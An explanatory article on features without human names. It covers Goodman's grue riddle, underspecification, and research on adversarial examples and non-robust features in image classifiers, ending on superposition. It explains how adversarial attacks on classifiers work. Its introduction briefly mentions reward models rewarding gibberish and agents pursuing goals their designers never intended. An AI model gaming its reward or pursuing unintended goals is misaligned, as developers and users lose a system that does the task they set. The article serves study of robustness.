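# Features without human names that classifiers, reward models and trained agents exploit

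## What it means for a learned feature to have no human name

In machine learning, a feature is any function that a model uses to turn its input, such as a photograph, a sentence or the state of a board game, into a number that affects its answer. People have words for some features. For example, an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) can use the feature "has a tail" to tell cats from cars. Most functions of a photograph have no word in any language, but a model may come to rely on one of them if it helps produce right answers in training.

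Researchers suspect that features without human names are behind several kinds of odd behaviour. Image classifiers can change their answer after an alteration that no person would notice. Networks that score chatbot answers sometimes give their highest marks to gibberish. Game-playing agents sometimes competently pursue a goal their designers never intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute this failure to how the agent generalizes, not to a mistake in the reward. Language models are often different, because further training on a narrow task can change their behaviour in ways that people do have ordinary words for, as though the model had taken on a malicious or a helpful character. Comparing these cases requires some vocabulary from machine learning and an old philosophical problem about what anyone can learn from examples.

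### Features as functions of the input

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write the definition as f: X → ℝ, where X is the set of possible inputs and ℝ the real numbers. They consider a task with two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and call a feature ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E stands for the average over the data. Suppose half the pictures show dogs (+1) and half show cats (−1), and a feature takes the value +1 on four dogs in five and on one cat in five, and −1 on the rest. The product y · f(x) is +1 for 80% of the pictures and −1 for 20%, which averages 0.6, so the feature is 0.6-useful. A classifier in this framework multiplies each of its features by a weight, adds the results to a constant b, and answers according to the sign of the total:

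C(x) = sgn(b + Σ w_f · f(x)).

Training picks weights that make a model's answers match the labels. A feature matters only if it helps with this, whether or not a person could recognize it. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a classifier has no particular reason to use ears or a tail rather than another pattern that predicts the label just as well.

Not everyone uses the word "feature" so broadly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of how networks store information, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, a concept that people can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron (one of its basic computing units). They are uneasy about the first because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature alongside "cat" and "car", although it looks like a mixture of the two. They object to the second because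 a network like AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might well discover a chemical structure that nobody at first understands. They tentatively settle on the third.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "feature" only for representations of human-interpretable concepts. Under that definition, a feature without a human name is nearly a contradiction, so this subject needs the broad definition. The worry about "cat plus car" is somewhat weaker if the broad definition requires the model to compute the function and use it, since few of the endless possible functions meet that requirement.

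A second ambiguity is that "feature" sometimes means something inside the network and sometimes something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate the two with terms from the philosophy of mind, calling the internal activity the "vehicle" of a representation and what it represents the "content". Researchers also use "feature" for different kinds of vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in the space of a network's activity, and components of circuits, and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Whether a feature has a human name is a question about content, that is, about what in the input a model responds to, wherever in the network that response occurs.

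### How training produces them

In supervised training, developers supply inputs with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of the model until its answers match. For example, a classifier might learn from photographs of skin lesions, each labeled with a doctor's diagnosis.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward rather than the right answer, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. For example, a program that earns a point for each maze it completes will gradually complete more mazes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, which could be as simple as "turn left at every fork."

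A language model also has a policy, which chooses the next token (often a word or part of one) based on the text so far. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. For example, it learns to give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, or by reinforcement learning.

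Training a language model with reinforcement learning requires a reward, and nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. The usual substitute is a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to give each answer a score. If people shown two recipes mostly prefer the clear one to the rambling one, the reward model learns to score the clear one higher. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly, so the reward model's features affect the language model too. If the score rises with some pattern in the text, training favours text with that pattern, whether or not the human judges cared about it.

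In-distribution inputs come from the same source as a model's training data, and out-of-distribution inputs come from a different one. If a network is trained on one hospital's X-rays, a new image from the same machine is in-distribution, but an image from another hospital's machine may not be. Developers normally test a model on held-out data, which are examples from the original source that they kept back during training. A good score on this test is evidence of how the model will perform on similar inputs, but only weak evidence of how it will perform on others. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that the training objective measures error only on data from the training source, so by definition it does not determine out-of-distribution performance. A feature that predicted the label well in training may be irrelevant or misleading elsewhere.

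### Why the data never settle which feature a system has learned

Suppose that in a set of training photographs every apple is red and every pear is green. A classifier could separate them by colour or by outline. Both rules fit every training picture and will pass a test on held-out pictures from the same orchard. The two rules would classify a green apple differently, but the data contain no green apples.

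The difficulty remains however carefully the photographs are chosen. Suppose a rule g gives the right label, +1 or −1, for every training input. Let h be the rule that agrees with g on those inputs and gives the opposite answer on all others. Then h fits the data exactly as well as g does. A thousand more examples will rule out this h, but the same construction on the larger training set gives another. Held-out tests help by exposing rules that differ from g on inputs the data source commonly produces, but they can't expose a rule that differs from g only on inputs the source never produces.

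The choice between rules that fit equally well also comes up in ordinary practice, even if rules like h sound contrived. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good held-out performance. They took working systems from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of outcomes from health records, and varied details that should not matter, such as the random seed, which fixes the arbitrary choices made at the start of training. The resulting models scored about the same on held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. Harder inputs alone should have made all the models worse together, so the differences suggest that the models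 had come to rely on different features.

Sometimes the data even favour an unwanted feature. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink could carry information from the doctor's examination that was missing from the rest of the image, so the most accurate model of those photographs would have to use it. In a clinic that used the network to help make the diagnosis, the marks would be missing because doctors would not have drawn them yet.

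### Green, grue and entrenched words

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the general problem its best-known form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). David Hume had argued two centuries earlier that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is the problem of which regularities people should extend into the future, given that any body of evidence contains a great many.

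Goodman's example depends on a fixed time t, say the start of 2030. An object is *grue* if it is either examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue. No object has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and because it was examined before t, it is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first dug up after t should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. Everyone expects it to be green, and Goodman asked what justifies that expectation.

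The rule h resembles grue, with "in the training set" in place of "examined before t". *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) applies the riddle to machine learning in a similar way, pointing out that "green" is intuitively the better induction but that the data and the two hypotheses do not by themselves require that choice.

Goodman argued that "grue" is not inherently more complicated than "green", even though its definition mentions a date. Let an object be *bleen* if either someone examines it before t and it is blue, or nobody does and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so to that person "green" would be the word with a date in it. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), accepts that this blocks a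 simple appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, because what counts as simple depends on the language. The riddle troubles Aaronson less than it did Goodman, and he thinks that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect to make bad predictions. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how a learner could tell which concepts fit the world. A solution that handled only colours and dates would also not be enough, which is why Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) extends the construction beyond the original example.

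According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox shows that learning by induction requires a distinction between projectible predicates, whose past instances support predictions about new ones, and those that are not projectible. Goodman based this distinction on how predicates have been used. People project *entrenched* predicates, which have a record of use in language and above all in earlier predictions. "Green" has a very long record of such use, while "grue" has almost none outside philosophy.

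Philosophers have not found this wholly satisfying. Kahane, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (online 2022), argues that it fails as a solution, and Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), points out that for all anyone knows the record might reflect an accident of history. W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that the habits built into language are no accident, because evolution shaped human perception so that green things look alike, and noticing them helped human ancestors survive. Buckner accepts this as a reason to give human categories some trust, but notes that it does not show that predicates no human would find natural are worse guides to the future, and some might work just as well.

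Entrenchment plausibly describes how people choose among rules that fit the same evidence, whether or not it justifies their choice. A network that starts from random numbers has no record of which predicates people have projected before, unless its training supplies one. Its choice among the rules that fit depends on its design, the training algorithm and the data. Labels such as "apple" and "pear" show which pictures belong together but contain very little information about which properties people have found worth projecting. Human text contains more, because it includes many sentences in which somebody calls a thing green and expects it to stay green. A model that learns to predict a large body of text might therefore learn people's entrenched predicates along with the grammar. Or it might learn how people use their words but still rely on quite different patterns in its own predictions.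 Experiments are needed to find out which of these happens and whether the result survives later training by reward.

### Three senses of "no human name"

A name can be longer than one word, as in "ink around the lesion." In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for machine concepts, but they allow that ordinary language might describe any such concept at sufficient length. Even so, a feature can be hard to name for several different reasons, which the phrase "no human name" tends to conflate.

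Sometimes people cannot perceive the pattern a network has learned, though they may still be able to describe it. Suppose a network can tell which of two factories made a camera from its photographs, using a regularity in the brightness of neighbouring pixels that is too faint for people to see. An engineer with the right instrument might still measure the regularity and describe it in a sentence.

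In other cases people perceive the pattern but cannot state the rule. Imagine a network that sorts handwriting by which of two schools the writer learned at. After some practice a clerk can usually do the same by looking, but nobody, including the clerk, can write instructions that a newcomer could follow. The 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 may be a similar real case. Every spectator could see the stones, but Hewitt and colleagues write that the general concept behind the move, if there was one, is still not understood.

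There are also features that people can name once they find them but would not have predicted. For example, a network that forecasts late parcels might rely on green ink on the address label, because a remote depot happens to stock green pens. How surprising such a feature is depends on who is predicting. A doctor who has read about the surgical ink will be quicker to suspect a similar case.

These boundaries can move as people learn new concepts. Hewitt and colleagues describe how Schut and others extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. A name can also fit less well than it seems to. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text, and they called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs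 from the human one in systematic ways. Goodman's example shows why such a difference is hard to rule out. An observer who watched a machine sort emeralds by "grue" before time t would report, on excellent evidence, that it sorted them by "green".

For every case, the later sections cover whether people can perceive the pattern, whether they can state the rule, and whether they would have predicted it in advance.

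## An image classifier trained on pictures that look mislabelled

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or constructed so that a model gives an answer people would reject. For example, a program can change the colours of a dog photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, and a network that confidently classified it as a dog may then classify it as a frog with equal confidence. Before 2019, researchers mostly regarded this as a malfunction. Some attributed it to a shortage of training images and others to the strange geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Many expected the problem to fade as networks improved.

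Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of these errors come from something the network has learned correctly. On their account, photographs of frogs contain faint patterns that photographs of dogs mostly lack. The same patterns appear in new photographs, so relying on them makes a network more accurate. The program that alters the dog picture adds frog patterns to it. Few people would have predicted these features, and they lack a human name chiefly because people cannot perceive them, although tests on human viewers bear on whether that is strictly true.

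### Useful features that a small change can reverse

The argument needs a distinction among features that are all useful in the sense already defined, E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero. Ilyas and colleagues first rescale every feature to have an average of zero and a variance of one, so that multiplying a feature by ten does not make it look ten times as useful. They then let an attacker add any change δ from a permitted set Δ(x), such as all changes below a certain size. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

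E[ inf_{δ ∈ Δ(x)} y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where "inf" picks out, for each input, the change that damages the feature most. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but fails this condition for every γ ≥ 0. On ordinary data it goes with the right label, and under the worst permitted attack it goes, on average, with the wrong one.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both very accurate and very easy to reverse. Suppose an image has 2,500 pixels, and each pixel equals 0.1 times the label y (+1 or −1) plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel matches the label only about 54% of the time. Averaging all 2,500 pixels cancels most of the noise. The mean is still 0.1y, but the standard deviation falls to 1/√2500 = 0.02, so the means of the two categories are five standard deviations either side of zero. A classifier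 that answers with the sign of the average makes about one mistake in 3.5 million images.

Now an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.2 against the label. That is only a fifth of the noise in any one pixel, but the shifts all point the same way, so they do not cancel. The average moves from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the classifier gets nearly every image wrong. On the rescaled measure, the average's usefulness falls from 0.98 to −0.98. A viewer might notice the change in overall brightness. If half the pixels, arbitrarily chosen, leaned the opposite way, a classifier could learn which ones and do just as well, and the attack would leave the overall brightness unchanged.

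Suppose the image also has one strong pixel, equal to 3y plus the same kind of noise. Its sign is wrong in about one in 740 images. An attack of 0.2 raises that only to about one in 390, so this feature is robust, though it is much less accurate than the average of the 2,500 weak pixels. The most accurate classifier uses both, but it gives the weak pixels so much influence that the attack still reverses nearly all its answers.

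Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this outcome, because it counts only mistakes on ordinary images. In adversarial training, a program attacks the training images at each step, and the network learns to give the right answers for the attacked versions. Training minimizes E[max_{δ ∈ Δ(x)} L(x + δ, y)], where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is. Relying on a feature that an attacker can reverse now raises the loss more than it lowers it.

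### Teaching a network with the wrong labels

A classifier that fails under attack might be relying on useful non-robust features, or it might just have blind spots. Ilyas and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They began with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as airplane, cat and truck, and trained an ordinary network on it. For each training image x they chose a target category t and searched for a nearby image that this network would classify as t:

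x_adv = argmin L_C(x′, t), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here L_C is the original network's loss, which is low when the network assigns t a high probability, and ε limits how far the new image may be from the old one. The search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly makes the small pixel change that lowers the loss fastest, then pulls the image back if it has moved farther than ε allows. Ilyas and colleagues ran it for 100 steps with ε = 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of that size spread evenly over them would move each by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

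They then replaced each altered image's original label with t, trained a new network from scratch on the result, and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. To a person, the training set looks full of errors, with pictures of cats labelled "deer". If the alterations had merely exploited blind spots in the original network, they would have taught the new network nothing about real deer.

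There were two versions of the training set. In one, the targets were random, so a cat picture was equally likely to get any of the ten labels, and what people see in the picture was almost no guide to its label. In the other, the targets were deterministic: each category's pictures got the label of the next category on the list, so every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog". Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals. The new networks had the following accuracy on ordinary test images:

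| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The figures for Restricted ImageNet are harder to judge because its groups are very uneven in size. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories it draws on, so if the test images come equally from each category, always answering "dog" would score about 58%. But it isn't obvious why training would have taught the new networks to do this, because every dog picture in the deterministic version had a label other than "dog".

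The deterministic result is more surprising because visible content predicts the label perfectly in that training set, where every picture of a cat is labelled "deer". A network could have learned this rule, ignored the faint patterns, and called every cat in the ordinary test set a deer. Ilyas and colleagues found that the new network gave the shifted answer for 16.2% of the test images and the correct answer for 43.7%, so it had followed the faint patterns more often than the visible content.

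They also repeated the construction using an adversarially trained network instead of the original one. Small changes seldom alter such a network's answers, so the search should add few useful patterns. A network trained on the resulting pictures gave the correct answer only 5.8% of the time and the shifted answer 65.5% of the time. With almost no other patterns to learn from, it had learned the shifted labels, as a person would have from the same pictures.

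*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) points out a practical consequence of the deterministic result. If someone alters the training images in the same way but leaves every label correct, the experiment differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues only in the names of the categories. The resulting classifier should therefore give a shifted answer, such as "bird" for a cat, about 43.7% of the time, even though nobody checking the training images and labels by eye would find anything wrong.

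### Removing the patterns, and sharing them between networks

If ordinary training picks up non-robust features because the images contain them, removing them from the images should make the trained network more robust. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a "robustified" training set. For each image x, they recorded g(x), the activity in the layer just before the network's final decision. They then altered a different, randomly chosen training image until it produced nearly the same activity, and gave the result the label of x. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so ideally only features that the robust network used would predict it.

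A network trained normally on this set had 85.4% accuracy on ordinary test images, 48.2% under attacks of size 0.25 and 21.9% under attacks of size 0.5. A network trained normally on the original images scored 95.3%, 4.5% and zero on the same tests. An adversarially trained network did far better than either under attack, scoring 82.5% and 70.9% respectively, so training on the new images gave only part of the protection that adversarial training does. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a matching "non-robust" set from an ordinary network's features. Training on that set gave 87.7% accuracy on ordinary images but almost no resistance to attack.

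The hypothesis also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples made to fool one network often fool another with a different design. The two networks may have learned the same faint patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the deterministic set, which they had made using ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from this set were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

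The paper's theorems concern a simple case with two bell-shaped clouds of points, one per category, with means μ and −μ and the same spread Σ. The best classifier here outputs the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. When the coordinates vary independently, it weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has the pixel average's mean of 0.1 and variance of 0.0004. Their weights are 1 and 250. A step of 0.01 along the second coordinate therefore affects the answer as much as a step of 2.5 along the first, but uses far less of an attacker's limit on ordinary distance.

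Ilyas and colleagues proved that vulnerability in this model comes from the mismatch between the two ways of measuring distance, and that for a fixed total variance it is smallest when the cloud spreads equally in all directions. Robust training learns the true mean but acts as though the data were noisier than they are, replacing each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ falls as the permitted attack grows. With λ = 10, for example, the two weights become about 0.84 and 0.94. The classifier has given up most of its reliance on the very accurate second coordinate, and some accuracy with it.

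Results about such simple clouds may not carry over to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier can reach perfect accuracy on ordinary Gaussian data even after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker. This does not happen on CIFAR-10, so the Gaussian model is better read as an illustration of the hypothesis than as evidence for it.

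### Whether something else taught the new network

In August 2019, the journal *Distill* published responses to the experiment, together with replies. One concern was that the attacks might have introduced features that people can see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, noted that a small attack can shift a robust feature slightly without reversing it. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. With random targets, the feature starts out unrelated to the new labels. After the attack, cats labelled "cat" score 1.1 and cats labelled "dog" score 0.9, so a higher score now weakly predicts the label "cat".

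To measure this leakage, Goh trained a classifier on only ten simple features that provably resist small attacks. Trained on the random-target images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, well above the 10% expected by chance. This is a lower bound, since more complex robust features might leak more. Trained on the deterministic-target images, it reached only 6.81%, because the robust features in that set point to the wrong category. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the concern was valid and said they had designed the deterministic set partly to address it. Leakage may therefore explain some of the 63.3% result, so the 43.7% result is stronger evidence despite the lower accuracy.

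*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unaltered images. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits (a dress might be an "8"), and a new network trained on the labelled clothing recognized 91% of real handwritten digits.

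Wallace argues that a trained network's mistakes contain information about what it has learned, and that a new network can recover some of it. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field as a frog. A new network trained on that mistake will learn the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs.

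The reply is fair, but people can see and name a green background. Learning from wrong labels therefore doesn't prove that hidden features exist, and the case for them has to rest on the size of the alterations. The case can rest on that in the deterministic set, because the labels came from a fixed rule rather than from the original network's mistakes. Without the alterations, a network trained on those labels would have learned only the shifted answers.

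### Attacks that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran set out to show that blind spots exist as well. The method uses the network under attack together with ten others trained on the same task from different random starts. Instead of only pushing an image towards the target category t, the search minimizes

L(f, x, t) + average of L(f_i, x, y),

where f is the network under attack and the f_i are the other ten. The image must fool f while the others continue to give the right answer y. Such attacks succeeded almost every time. With a limit on the change to each pixel, they then fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

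Nakkiran then repeated the deterministic experiment with these images. The new network scored 2.5% or 2.8% on the ordinary test set, depending on how the attack measured the size of the alterations, and mostly gave the shifted answers. Standard attacks in the same set-up gave 23.7% and 33.2%, both well below 43.7%. In the 23.7% case, the new network gave the shifted answer 40.4% of the time, more often than the right one. Nakkiran used larger alterations and a smaller network, among other differences. Whether a network relies more on faint patterns than on visible content evidently depends on such details, though its ability to learn those patterns may not.

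Nakkiran also built a task with no subtle features to exploit. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But a network trained until it fitted nearly all 10,000 examples, including the mislabelled ones, misclassified images after changes of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had begun to memorize the wrong labels.

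Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that such examples come purely from the dataset. They said that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful non-robust features would remain. They added that other networks learned nothing from images made with attacks that didn't fool them, which fits their account of why attacks transfer.

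That left open how common each kind of attack is. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four extra copies of the attacked network, each trained from a different random start. The researchers took the change in the copies' average answer after an attack and divided it by the typical difference between the copies' answers to real images of the two categories. A score near 1 means that the copies respond as though a real cat had become a real deer. The paper calls an attack an "adversarial bug" if its score is near 0, which means the copies hardly respond to it.

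On CIFAR-10 the proportion depended on the attack's strength. When no pixel value could change by more than 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The paper's explanation is that blind spots often need a smaller change than real features do, but a search that follows the network's gradients tends to find the features once the allowed change is large enough. The bugs were also fragile. About 86% of them stopped fooling the network after the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes it had met in training, while standard attacks still worked about 95% of the time.

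The score has a built-in bias because it would count a useful feature as a bug if only one of the networks learned it. Crawford and colleagues accept that there is probably no sharp boundary between bugs and useful features. But training on their sets made only of bugs gave accuracy close to guessing, 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with deterministic ones.

They also tested sharpness-aware minimization as a way to fix the bugs. This training method favours networks whose performance survives small changes to their internal numbers. It cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But manipulating the network's useful features still took a change of the same size, about a quarter of what an adversarially trained network required. This result is close to the prediction in the 2019 reply.

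### Features that depend on how a network learns

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a different challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argued that a real feature should be useful for more than one kind of learning. A person who knows what a tail looks like can use that knowledge to sort pictures of animals, complete a torn photograph or draw a cat. They trained networks in four ways on robust and non-robust image sets of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues had built by matching a network's internal activity. One way was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, the network learned to match two altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches or remove added noise. A simple classifier then used what each network had learned.

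Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached on natural images, and took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones, although the two sets had looked about equally useful in 2019. Non-robust features extracted from the copy-matching network also depended on the training method, giving 60.0% accuracy under the same kind of training and 18.7% under ordinary training with labels. Attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

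Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a method of training. Their results are better evidence that the features are tied to the method than that they are shortcuts. A method that doesn't use labels has no reason to favor a faint pattern over the visible picture, which in the non-robust set usually shows something from another category. The pattern predicts the label just as well whether or not such a method learns it. The results do count against the idea that any good learner would find these features, since what a network finds depends on its training objective as well as the images.

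### Trouble with the definition

Some critics accepted the experiment but not its definition of non-robust features. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature f, there is another feature f′ that agrees with f on all the data but behaves differently just outside them, where an attacker can manipulate it. The rule h and Goodman's "grue" are constructed the same way. The definition allows this because it covers every possible function, including ones that no network would ever compute.

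Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gave a more concrete version of the problem for linear features, which are weighted sums of pixels. Their usefulness under attack is

E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ,

where a is the list of weights, ‖a‖_* measures how far an attack of size 1 can move the weighted sum, and ‖a‖_Σ is how much the sum varies over ordinary data. Adding up many weak and fragile features can give a large first term and a larger second one, as with the 2,500 pixels. But mixing one strong robust feature with one useless fragile feature has the same effect. The mixture meets the definition, although everything useful in it is robust.

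Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but observed that their experiment distinguishes the two cases. An attack on the mixture would reverse only its useless part, so in the deterministic set the robust part would still appear with the wrong label. A network trained on that set would then fail on ordinary images, but theirs did not. The experiment thus supports a stronger claim than the definition can express, and Goh described finding a definition that separates the two cases as an open problem.

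### How much of the original claim survives

The central result has held up. In 2026 Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with deterministic ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) extended the result to medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, applying the random-target method to five sets of small images. Accuracy averaged over the categories was 59.24% on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, compared with 50%. Since they used only random targets, some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described.

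The robustified training set has fared worse. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on such images was only 12% to 19% accurate under stronger attacks than those of 2019, depending on the type of attack. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell to 2.0% under attacks of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Bugs do not seem to explain the gap, because more than 90% of the successful attacks changed features that the other copies also used. Crawford and colleagues infer that the robust features in the new images consist partly of non-robust ones, which a network learns again when it trains normally. A developer therefore cannot reliably remove these features by editing the images once, and has to change how the network learns.

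Mouton and colleagues found that, without an attacker, such features mostly help when the test images resemble the training images, but can hurt when they don't. On the original tissue slides, ordinary training scored 88.55% and adversarial training 76.08%. After blurring, added noise and similar damage to the images, ordinary training fell to 24.89% and adversarial training to 45.78%. The order also reversed on three of the other four sets, but not on the pneumonia X-rays.

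Even undamaged photographs can mislead a classifier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared standard and adversarially trained networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For one common design, only the standard network was right on 5,002 images, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 2,140. Removing fine detail from the 2,140 images let the standard network get 31.8% of them right. Some recovery is expected in any group of images chosen because a network got them wrong, and any two networks will disagree about some pictures. The fine detail still seemed to matter, but moving it to another picture produced the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time, so the misleading feature must involve both the detail and the picture around it.

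The experiments still support the claim that such features exist, but in a narrower form than the 2019 title suggests. Ordinary training with labels leads image classifiers to rely on patterns that are too faint for people to notice but still predict the labels of new photographs from the same source. Strong standard attacks work mostly by changing those patterns, while many of the weakest attacks exploit flaws specific to a single network. The experiments reveal much less about what the patterns are, because they detect the patterns only through another network's accuracy.

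## What the classifier's hidden features are, and whether people can see them

The patterns that image classifiers exploit might be concepts that group things in ways no person does, or they might be by-products of familiar concepts, such as a bit of texture from a dog's nose or an accidental mixture of "wheel" and "feather". People may also faintly perceive some of these patterns without knowing it. Researchers have investigated these possibilities by studying how networks store features and by showing adversarial images to people.

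### Storing more features than there are dimensions

The activity of a layer with 100 neurons is a list of 100 numbers, or a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Many researchers assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in this space, so that the activity h is roughly a sum:

h = Σ aᵢfᵢ + b,

where fᵢ is the direction for feature i, aᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current image, and b is a constant. Later layers read a feature by measuring how far the activity points in its direction. If all the directions were at right angles, no feature would disturb the reading of another, but a space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 such directions.

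Photographs can show far more than 100 kinds of thing, though any one photograph shows only a few. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which is called superposition. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product fᵢ · fⱼ, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if the directions are the same. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, positive or negative. If "bicycle" overlaps "antler" by 0.1, a picture of a bicycle produces a false antler reading of 0.1. The network can subtract a little from every reading and treat anything below zero as absent. This works well as long as few features are present at once.

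An attacker can make the small errors add up. Suppose 80 features each overlap "antler" by 0.1, and the attacker can change any feature by at most 0.05. Raising "antler" alone by 0.05 raises its reading by 0.05. Raising one of the other features by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to that reading, but raising all 80 adds 80 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.4, which makes the full attack nine times as strong. If an overlap is negative, the attacker lowers that feature instead. If the limit instead applies to the sum of the squared changes, the best attack through these overlaps is only about a third stronger than changing "antler" alone.

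### Experiments on superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tests whether such overlaps cause vulnerability. It uses a version of a toy network from Elhage and colleagues. The network takes in 100 numbers, compresses them into 20 units and is trained to reproduce the original 100. Each number counts as one feature, so the researchers can measure every overlap exactly. The network computes h = Wx and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a table of weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When features are rarely present, the network learns to store more of them than it has units.

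In one experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks, varying the chance that a feature was present from 100% down to 10%. They then attacked each network with changes of up to a tenth of the typical input's size. Networks with more superposition generally made larger errors under attack, although vulnerability dipped when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. In another experiment, they varied robustness and measured superposition. Networks trained on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs stored fewer features per unit. In a pair they examined closely, the average overlap in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one.

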